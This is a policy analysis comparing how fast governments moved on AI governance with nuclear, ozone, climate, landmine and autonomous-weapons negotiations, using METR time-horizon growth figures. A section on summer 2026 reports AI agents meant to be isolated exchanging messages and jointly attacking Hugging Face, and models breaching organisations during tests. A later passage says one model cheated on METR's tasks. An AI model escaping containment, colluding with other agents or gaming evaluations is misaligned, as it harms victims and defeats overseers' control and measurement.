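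Hiroshima is evidence against the opposite assumption, that a large enough shock will produce agreement. Governments had seen two cities destroyed, yet their talks were deadlocked within three years, and the IAEA was not created until 1957. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, give some of the credit to President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace initiative, which promoted civilian nuclear technology. The agency would not have existed without the bomb, but the bombings do not explain why states created it when they did.

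The theory that crises produce agreements explains binding limits better. The Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole, and the test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, although earlier talks had helped make both agreements possible. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits without a preceding crisis, but they never bound the United States.

Chernobyl also supports the theory, though having a capable agency already in place mattered too. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the disaster with forcing agreement on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. Young points to Hans Blix, the capable head of the IAEA when the reactor exploded, who was able to use the alarm to promote the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents and get them drafted.

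A shock can also damage an existing regime. Young's example is a treaty on northern fur seals, which the United States declined to extend in the 1980s. Many people attributed this to a sharp fall in seal numbers and to animal rights advocates' belief that the treaty was inadequate. An AI disaster might similarly persuade a government that its current commitments are useless and lead it to abandon them before anyone has agreed on a replacement.

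### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

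These incidents came close to what the crisis theory describes. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues had named loss of control over an AI system as one kind of crisis that might make cooperation possible. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The attack may have produced the agreement, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

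The order of events only weakly supports this. Trump had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Chesterman also points to the earlier release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He writes that by mid-2026 it had raised cybersecurity concerns that were starting to change how people thought about the case for international red lines. A new capability may therefore have moved the governments towards talks before its misuse or failure did.

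The incidents could still have influenced what the two sides agreed. Runaway AI agents were among the risks Bessent wanted to discuss, and a channel for reporting accidents is an obvious response to that summer's accidents. To show that the attack caused the agreement, historians would need evidence that one government changed its position after July, such as an official's later account or a dated negotiating draft.

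Even if the incidents caused the agreement, they did not overcome the main resistance. Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. The most immediate restraint came from a company, OpenAI, which paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The known victims were a few organisations, and people could reasonably see the attack as one company's failure to contain a test. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments accept exceptional measures more readily when they see an incident as a shared international danger. The incidents of summer 2026 were probably too small a shock to test their theory fairly.

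### The case for expecting a slow start

AI combines several of the worst conditions for agreement: the rivalry and inspection problem of the early nuclear years, and the private control and scientific disagreement that nuclear negotiators largely escaped. The UN set up a commission in January 1946 to propose international controls on nuclear energy, but after three years governments had not agreed on a treaty. If similar conditions produce similar results, it was predictable in November 2023 that AI would still have no binding limits three years later, even before allowing for the speed of technical change. The nuclear case is a weaker excuse for the lack of a mandate on AI. The 1946 commission was told to make specific proposals, though not to draft a treaty, and no international body has been told to do even that for frontier AI.

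The argument for a slow start leans heavily on the nuclear comparison, which many specialists dislike. Hatz sorts their objections by author:

- *Breadth*: Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour point out that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology.
- *Detection*: Stewart argues that AI is digital and difficult to detect.
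- *Private developers*: Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart stress the part that companies and other non-state groups play in research.
- *Disputed risk*: Boudreaux and colleagues note that people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the cases are not closely similar, because it gives researchers precise terms for describing strategic competition, helps them recognize policies that are unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Backovsky and Bryson answer the point about detection more directly. They argue that advanced AI depends on physical infrastructure, since computing takes space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble controls on some nuclear equipment.

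Hatz's defence works for people designing institutions, but it isn't enough for forecasting how fast countries will agree, because a forecast needs the cases to be alike in the conditions that affect agreement. Most of the differences the critics list would make AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons. If the critics are right, the IAEA is a poor model for an AI agency, but slow progress on AI is easier to excuse.

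A better reply to the case for a slow start is that American policy changed when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, although rivalry, secrecy and private control stayed much the same. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and sponsored a UN resolution on AI, whereas the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel's members. The six conditions cannot explain that change, but they help to explain why even the Biden administration, which was friendlier to cooperation, never obtained a negotiating mandate.

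### The case that states could have done more

AI governance has two advantages that climate diplomacy lacked. Only two states control most frontier AI, and a small number of firms build the models and chips. Both governments can put heavy pressure on those firms. Young observes that acid rain was easier to regulate in Europe than in North America because some countries, such as West Germany, were both large polluters and important victims. The United States and China face a similar situation with AI accidents, since a runaway system in either country could harm both.

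Several useful measures would also have cost little. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by:

- drafting treaty texts in advance, with agreed red lines, so that negotiators can use them quickly
- giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency
- building back-channels between governments and networks of technical experts
- expanding trusted ways for companies to share information about failures.

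None of these measures requires either country to reveal model weights or limit model capability. The technical institutes have begun contacts between experts, but China is outside their network, and the American-Chinese channel still had no agreed rules in November 2026.

States also chose to keep an earlier forum weak. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich democracies launched in 2020, might have become a place to develop rules, but according to Backovsky and Bryson, the first Trump administration insisted on a clause that kept it from developing high-level norms or policy. The partnership's steering committee then interpreted the clause so strictly that it treated AI governance as an unsuitable subject for its experts. Bryson was one of those experts and found the work frustrating, so this account is a participant's complaint, but their paper quotes the clause.

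Defenders of the governments can answer that such measures are easy to adopt because they achieve little. A draft treaty kept in reserve would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and an expert network cannot make a rival government honest. They can also say that the options were not politically possible, because an American president who rejects international control of AI would not have allowed them. China might also have refused once talks moved from general principles to inspections.

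The point about easy measures has some merit, although Blix's work after Chernobyl suggests that preparation can matter a great deal once circumstances change. The point about American opposition is weaker because it counts a government's decision as part of the problem's difficulty. By that standard, no government could be faulted for refusing to agree, because its refusal would count as evidence that the problem was hard.

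The six conditions explain well why AI has no binding limits or working verification. They explain the lack of a mandate less well, because a mandate commits governments only to start drafting. In December 1990 the United States firmly opposed targets for its own emissions, but it still allowed negotiations on a climate convention to begin.

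## How fast each problem was growing

The comparison so far has measured diplomacy in calendar years. Some people who worry about AI object that governments responding as quickly as their predecessors did will still fall behind if the danger grows faster. By the best-known measure, AI grew much faster between 2023 and 2026 than the other three problems had, so a diplomatic record that looks ordinary in calendar years could be a bad one.

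### The argument from speed

Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison made an early version of this argument in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. Arms control had developed over decades, they wrote, but AI was spreading "at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations impossible". They wanted restraints before countries built AI into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives. Some experts then expected machines to do so within five years, which implies a deadline of about 2028. None of the three earlier efforts had produced binding limits in five years.

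The reasoning assumes that rules must exist before the danger reaches some critical level, that faster growth gets it there sooner, and that negotiations take about the same number of years however fast the problem is growing. If so, diplomats can match the pace of every precedent and still finish too late. Kissinger and Allison's own plan had the same difficulty, since it put a national discussion before an international one.

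Others have also worried that there may be too little time to learn to govern AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) asked in the subtitle of *The AI Power Paradox* whether states could learn to govern AI "before it's too late". Bremmer later made the same argument in Abu Dhabi, warning that AI does not allow decades for a response. Chesterman calls climate change a slow-moving crisis and AI a fast-moving one, and adds that international norms take time that people might not have.

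By November 2026 some researchers were talking about extreme risks from AI arriving within months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If that happened, even the two years that climate negotiators needed for a mandate would be too long. The article says that most people in the small AI safety community still expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and that many of their premises are hotly contested.

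Slowing the technology would help as much as speeding up the talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after the summer's hacking incidents. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

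### Four growth series

No single measure covers all four problems, so the table uses a familiar measure for each, and two for climate. The nuclear figures are declassified American ones. The CFC figures come from mostly Western and Japanese manufacturers. The CFC and emissions figures are rounded.

| Problem | Measure | Start of window | End of window | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
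| Nuclear | American bombs | 2 (1945) | 50 (1948) | 25-fold | 4.6 |
| Ozone | Yearly production of F-11 and F-12 | 700,000 tonnes (1977) | 640,000 tonnes (1980) | Down 9% | None |
| Climate | Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement | 22 billion tonnes (1988) | 23 billion tonnes (1991) | Up about 5% | Less than 0.1 |
| Climate | Carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa | 352 parts per million (1988) | 356 parts per million (1991) | Up 1% | Less than 0.1 |
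| AI | METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | About 270-fold | 8 |

The nuclear multiple is large partly because the stockpile started so small. If the United States had owned three bombs at the end of 1945 instead of two, the multiple would be 17 rather than 25. Most of the increase came in the last year, when the stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 50 and the talks were already failing.

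CFC production peaked in 1974, at more than 800,000 tonnes, before scientific warnings and spray-can bans reduced demand. It was rising again by the time governments met in Montreal. Even while production fell, the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere kept growing, because the gases last for decades.

### Working out the AI figure

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and usually averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

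*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can run by itself.

In its January table, METR (2026) gave OpenAI's original GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released five days after the Bletchley Declaration scored 3.6, so either is a fair starting point. On 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is about 274 times as long as 3.5 minutes, which is a little more than eight doublings.

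On 3 March 2026, between the two measurements, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR published the January table, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

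Such errors have little effect on a count of doublings. If either figure were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by one. In the next table, the starting figure stays at GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and the final figure varies.

| End point | Horizon | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, bottom of the likely range | 5.3 hours | 91 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, central estimate | About 12 hours | 206 | 7.7 |
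| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 274 | 8.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, on a newer set of tasks | About 40 hours | 686 | 9.4 |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model measured in February 2026. The likely range for its time horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, although the central estimate is below the 16-hour threshold in METR's warning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is missing because it cheated and METR would not stand behind any horizon for it. Metavert gives its horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

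The last row comes from the newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR on 20 November. They appeared after the three-year window closed, but OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra within it, in September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, taken here as 40 hours, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would double ten times in three years. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the last row should carry less weight than the others.

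Outside checks support the trend more than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. He found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

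Some of these doublings were easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon therefore grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 were in this easier range. The other five, from 30 minutes to 16 hours, are still more doublings than any of the other problems had in three years.

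AI progress may be accelerating. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, according to the Indian Express. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, each doubling will take less time and the argument from speed will get stronger. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

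### What happens to the ranking

Without adjusting for growth, climate has the best record, and AI's rank against nuclear and ozone depends on how much credit the Council of Europe's convention deserves. After adjusting for growth, AI ranks last. Climate negotiators had their mandate before yearly emissions had risen by 4 per cent. Ozone diplomats had no mandate after three years, but CFC production had fallen in that time. The nuclear talks were deadlocked while the American stockpile grew 25-fold. States had no mandate on AI after growth of at least 270-fold.

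Counting time in doublings weakens AI's strongest result, its early first assessment, the least. The interim International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4o, which had a horizon of five or six minutes. States therefore had their first assessment before the horizon had doubled from GPT-4's. The UN panel compares much worse on this measure. When governments created it in August 2025, the best measured model was GPT-5, whose horizon of 214 minutes was about sixty times GPT-4's.

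Taken literally, however, the adjustment sets a standard no government could meet. Climate negotiators obtained their mandate in about a twentieth of the time emissions took to double. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI diplomats would have had to obtain theirs in about five days. A standard that every negotiation would fail cannot distinguish good diplomacy from bad.

The later history also suggests that how long diplomacy takes depends little on how fast the problem is growing. The first binding limits took nearly eighteen years on nuclear weapons, the slowest case, which is only about twice the nine years they took on climate, the fastest. Growth over the same periods differed far more. The American nuclear stockpile doubled almost fourteen times before the test ban, whereas CFC production rose by about 15 per cent before the Montreal Protocol and carbon dioxide emissions by about a tenth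 before the Kyoto Protocol.

This supports one assumption of the argument from speed, that negotiations take years however fast the problem is growing. Calendar years are therefore the fairer unit for judging how hard governments tried, but growth is better for judging whether they did enough, and by that standard the AI record is much weaker. At the current pace, METR's horizon would double thirty times in the nine years that climate negotiators took. It would then cover tasks that take a person tens of thousands of working years, so the trend will break or become meaningless long before that.

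### Bombs, tonnes and minutes

The comparison covers weapons in storage, a yearly flow of chemicals, a gas building up in the air, and scores on a test. Different choices of what to measure would change the result. For example, the power of a single bomb grew much less from 1945 to 1948 than the number of bombs. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on a mirror site of the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. "Eight doublings" describes results on METR's tasks, and does not mean that AI became 270 times more capable, let alone 270 times more dangerous.

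Governance also partly determines how fast a problem grows. The number of American bombs grew because the talks failed to stop production, and CFC production fell partly because the United States and other countries had banned most spray cans. Adjusting for growth therefore double-counts both the failure of the nuclear talks and the success of the spray-can bans.

The best-supported objection is that capability is not harm. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually mark them, which is rarely true of ordinary work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch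 AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The gap is also large inside AI companies. OpenAI says its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of around two hours on real work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart implies, and that OpenAI's are also growing more slowly.

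This is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will soon replace researchers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, the danger that governments have seen most of so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. Hacking is similarly easy to check, because an attempt to break into a system usually either works or doesn't, and METR's tasks include cybersecurity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need good judgement about research. METR's curve is probably a fair rough guide to the growth of the danger from cyberattacks, but nobody knows how a longer horizon translates into the risk of losing control over AI systems.

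Slow growth can also hide the harm done by delay. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emitted in 1988 is still in the air, and F-11 lasts about fifty years, so each year of delay added pollution that later treaties could not remove. AI companies replace their leading models within about a year, so a treaty adopted in 2030 could cover almost every leading model then in use. The main things it could not undo are the publication of model weights, since nobody can recall the copies, and any disaster that had already happened. Delay is therefore less certain to cause harm with AI than it was with climate, where the damage built up gradually, and the growth figures do not show how likely that harm is.

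### The risk of early rules

There is a reasonable case for waiting when a technology is changing fast. Chesterman cites a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British writer on technology. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what the rules should be, but hard to control by the time people know. Chesterman's example of acting too early is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Read literally, it meant people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. His example of acting too late is social media, where governments are struggling with harms after two decades of inaction.

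The European Commission made a mild version of the first mistake in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them before the Act passed in 2024. A treaty would be harder to repair because every party would have to agree. If negotiators at Bletchley had written detailed limits around the models of the day, whose time horizons were under four minutes, the limits might have been obsolete before enough parliaments had ratified them.

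Ozone negotiators partly addressed this problem by letting parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. Kissinger and Allison similarly expected early decisions on AI to need repeated revision. Revising limits works best when everyone agrees on what to measure. Tonnes of F-11 were the same measure in 1992 as in 1987, whereas METR has had to replace or extend its tasks twice in 2026 alone.

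Detailed limits on what models may do would therefore have been risky in 2023, and may still be. A duty to report serious accidents would not go out of date so easily, because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. The risk of writing the wrong rules is an even weaker reason to refuse a negotiating mandate, since negotiators would have had years to watch the technology change before agreeing on a text.

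## Comparison with other international negotiations

Nuclear weapons, ozone and climate change are the usual precedents for AI governance because governments eventually agreed on treaties about them. Few people write the history of talks that lead nowhere, so the comparison is subject to selection bias. AI governance may look weak beside famous successes when it would look ordinary beside a fair mixture of successes and failures. Or, conversely, a slow start may look harmless because the slow starters people remember are the ones that recovered.

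Hardly anyone cites the failed attempt to agree a global forest convention as a precedent for AI. In July 1990 the leaders of the G7 supported conventions on both forests and climate, and both subjects went to the Rio summit of 1992. Governments signed the climate convention there, but Malaysia, India and other developing countries would not accept international rules for their forests. The summit therefore produced only non-binding principles on forests, and there is still no global forest convention.

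### How often talks fail

Researchers have counted failed negotiations most carefully in trade. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) traced the preferential trade agreements that the United States and Canada set out to negotiate between 1980 and 2020, and found that 46 per cent of the attempts failed. Talks counted as failed if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. The failed talks lasted at least 161 years in total. Earlier studies missed these failures because they looked only at completed agreements. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic* (Konken and Lee, 2020) put the failure rate for the two countries' investment treaties at about a third.

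These rates cannot be applied directly to AI, because most of the talks involved a few governments and were about money. Konken also found that a change of leader during the talks made failure more likely, and American policy on AI has shifted since the change of president in January 2025. Konken counts negotiations only once governments have announced them and held at least one round. A treaty on frontier AI has not yet reached that stage, and the number of proposals that never do is "in effect, unknowable".

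### Nine more problems

The table applies the same starting-date rule to nine other problems. Where there is no treaty, the count runs to 21 November 2026.

| Problem | Starting date and document | Position three years later | Years to a treaty | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 21 May 1986, decision by the IAEA's board | Treaty in force | 0.4 | No major nuclear power |
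| Biological weapons | 20 December 1968, General Assembly request for an expert report | Treaty adopted four days earlier | 3.0 | France and China, until 1984 |
| Landmines | 16 December 1993, General Assembly call to stop exports | New restrictions adopted, ban in preparation | 3.8 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Pandemics | 19 May 2020, World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19 | Drafting under way | 5.0 | United States |
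| High-seas wildlife | 17 November 2004, General Assembly resolution | One meeting of a working group | 18.6 | Russia; the United States signed but did not ratify |
| Plastic pollution | 27 June 2014, UN Environment Assembly resolution | No mandate | None after 12.4 | Nobody, but oil producers resist limits |
| Autonomous weapons | 15 November 2013, decision to hold expert talks | Three informal meetings | None after 13.0 | Nobody |
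| Cyber operations by states | 4 December 1998, General Assembly resolution | No mandate; regional treaty on cybercrime | None after 28.0 | Russia and China, from the regional treaty |
| Forests | 22 December 1989, General Assembly resolution | Non-binding principles | None after 36.9 | Nobody |

Some of these starting dates are too late, which makes the negotiations look faster than they were. States had banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, and counting from then, the treaty of 1971 took 46 years. A 1980 protocol had already restricted landmines. The starting date for autonomous weapons is too early, because the document used to set it opened a discussion without calling the weapons a danger. The sample is also not random. It consists of problems that became well known, so it probably includes too few failures.

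### What the quick treaties left out

Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because they left the harder problem of chemical weapons for later. Britain proposed this separation in 1968. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, having concluded that they were of little military use, and the Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971. The treaty bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does provide for inspections, did not open for signature until 1993.

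The landmine ban was quick because its supporters stopped waiting for the major military powers. In May 1996, governments negotiating by consensus agreed only to restrict landmines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa the next year and sign a complete ban. They adopted the text in September 1997, under rules that allowed a vote. The United States asked for exemptions, did not get them and stayed out. The ban still changed the behaviour of many countries that joined, but in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia.

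### Reporting nuclear accidents

The convention on early notification of a nuclear accident is the fastest case in the table and the closest to what the United States and China are now discussing for AI incidents. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. On 21 May the IAEA's board ordered experts to draft an agreement. They met in July and August, and governments adopted the text on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It entered into force a month later.

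A party must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, when an accident in its civilian or military facilities releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must say what happened, when and where, and then send the details those countries need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

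The speed had several causes besides the shock. The IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, so the drafters had something to work from. Governments gave up little by accepting the duty, since it did not limit any reactor. Concealment was also hard, because neighbouring countries could measure the radiation. Of these causes, only the light duty clearly applies to AI. No agency has a comparable draft ready, and an AI system that copies itself or breaks into a network does not set off detectors in other countries as the radiation did.

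### The slow cases

COVID-19 killed millions of people, far more than Chernobyl, yet the pandemic agreement took five years. Governments agreed to negotiate within 19 months, then argued over whether poorer countries that share samples of dangerous viruses should get a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines. The United States left the talks in January 2025. The agreement was adopted that May, but it left the vaccine question to an annex that must be agreed before countries can sign. A shock therefore does not speed up a treaty much if governments disagree about how to share the benefits.

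No comparable shock prompted the high-seas treaty. Governments took more than ten years to get from a working group to a mandate, and another eight to adopt a text.

The ozone and climate negotiations both went from a mandate to a treaty text in under four years, but the plastics talks weaken the case for expecting the same elsewhere. Governments agreed a mandate on plastics in March 2022, with a deadline at the end of 2024. Sessions in Busan and Geneva ended without a text, and there is still none after 4.7 years. Oil-producing countries do not want the treaty to limit plastic production, and the talks have worked by consensus.

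AI governance most resembles cyber diplomacy. Russia proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 1998, and states adopted it without a vote. Three years later there was no negotiating mandate, but the Council of Europe had just opened a convention on cybercrime for signature. Its drafters had begun work before 1998, it covered crime rather than attacks by states, and Russia and China stayed out. AI governance is in nearly the same position in November 2026, and its treaty also came from the Council of Europe. Government experts agreed eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace in 2015, and governments agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent forum, but states have never adopted a binding treaty on their own cyber operations.

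### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that users will probably not know exactly who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. Not every military drone is an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a person may make all the targeting decisions for a remotely operated drone, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

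Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its parties told their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on the questions the technology raised. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the treaty's review conference set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 the parties accepted some general principles, including that humans must remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

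Campaigners hoped for a negotiating mandate at the next review conference, in December 2021. Russia, the United States and others resisted, and the subject went back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* quotes the American delegation as arguing that a non-binding text would clarify what existing law requires and promote responsible behaviour. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

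In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, the parties asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (UN, 2025). Stop Killer Robots objected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this was far from negotiating an outcome. The experts were to meet for ten days a year, or thirty days over three years.

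Support for a treaty grew during that time. The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that at one session in 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners want the November review conference to agree on a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

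The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up proceedings (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Most states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the following days.

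| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

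Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any kind of negotiation, so the majority kept giving up wording in the hope of reaching a text Russia could accept. Løvold is not a neutral witness, because he works with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. But Swiss radio and television also reported objections to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

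The final decision, on 21 November, gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the decision a "significant achievement" and says a binding instrument is still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. If the experts finish on time, governments will have taken fifteen years to reach a text, which may not be binding.

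### What the consensus rule did

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Any deal is therefore likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The rule also gave the majority a reason to weaken its own proposals, since it could get only a weak text or none. The rule will apply again in 2028 because the experts must also work by consensus.

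Accounts differ on who wanted the weaker text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of a plan that about 100 countries supported. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to those opposing binding rules. But it also says European and NATO states and China were willing to consider a new protocol, which is hard to reconcile with that list. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise.

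The CCW has produced no new law regulating a weapon in thirty years, and its 2003 protocol concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Supporters of stronger rules have twice negotiated treaties outside it, on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. They could do so again with the 163 states that voted in October. Defenders of the consensus rule usually argue that a treaty is worth little without the countries that make the weapons. They are partly right, because Russia and the United States would not have to join a treaty that others adopted by majority vote. The consensus rule explains the lack of a treaty text, but not these two governments' unwillingness to restrain themselves.

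### Nye's two decades

Joseph Nye compared cyber diplomacy with nuclear diplomacy in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011). He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union did not negotiate directly about the size and balance of their arsenals until the third decade of the nuclear age. He called early comprehensive plans such as Baruch's "total nonstarters". The first successful agreements were narrower, with a test ban that was easy to verify and a Non-Proliferation Treaty that mainly restrained countries other than the two superpowers. Nye therefore advised governments to begin cooperating on cyber security by tackling crime and terrorism, where the major powers had a common interest. American and Chinese officials have begun their AI talks with much the same subjects.

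The analogy is less convincing as a timetable. In 2011 Nye wrote that the World Wide Web was only two decades old and suggested that cyber cooperation might be nearing its turning point. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), he wrote that massive cyber vulnerability was approaching the two-decade mark. Nye (2017) dated the problem from the late 1990s instead, which again put cooperation at about two decades and meant the prediction could still come true. With 1998 as the starting date, the voluntary norms of 2015 arrived roughly on schedule, but a binding treaty is already ten years late compared with the nuclear test ban.

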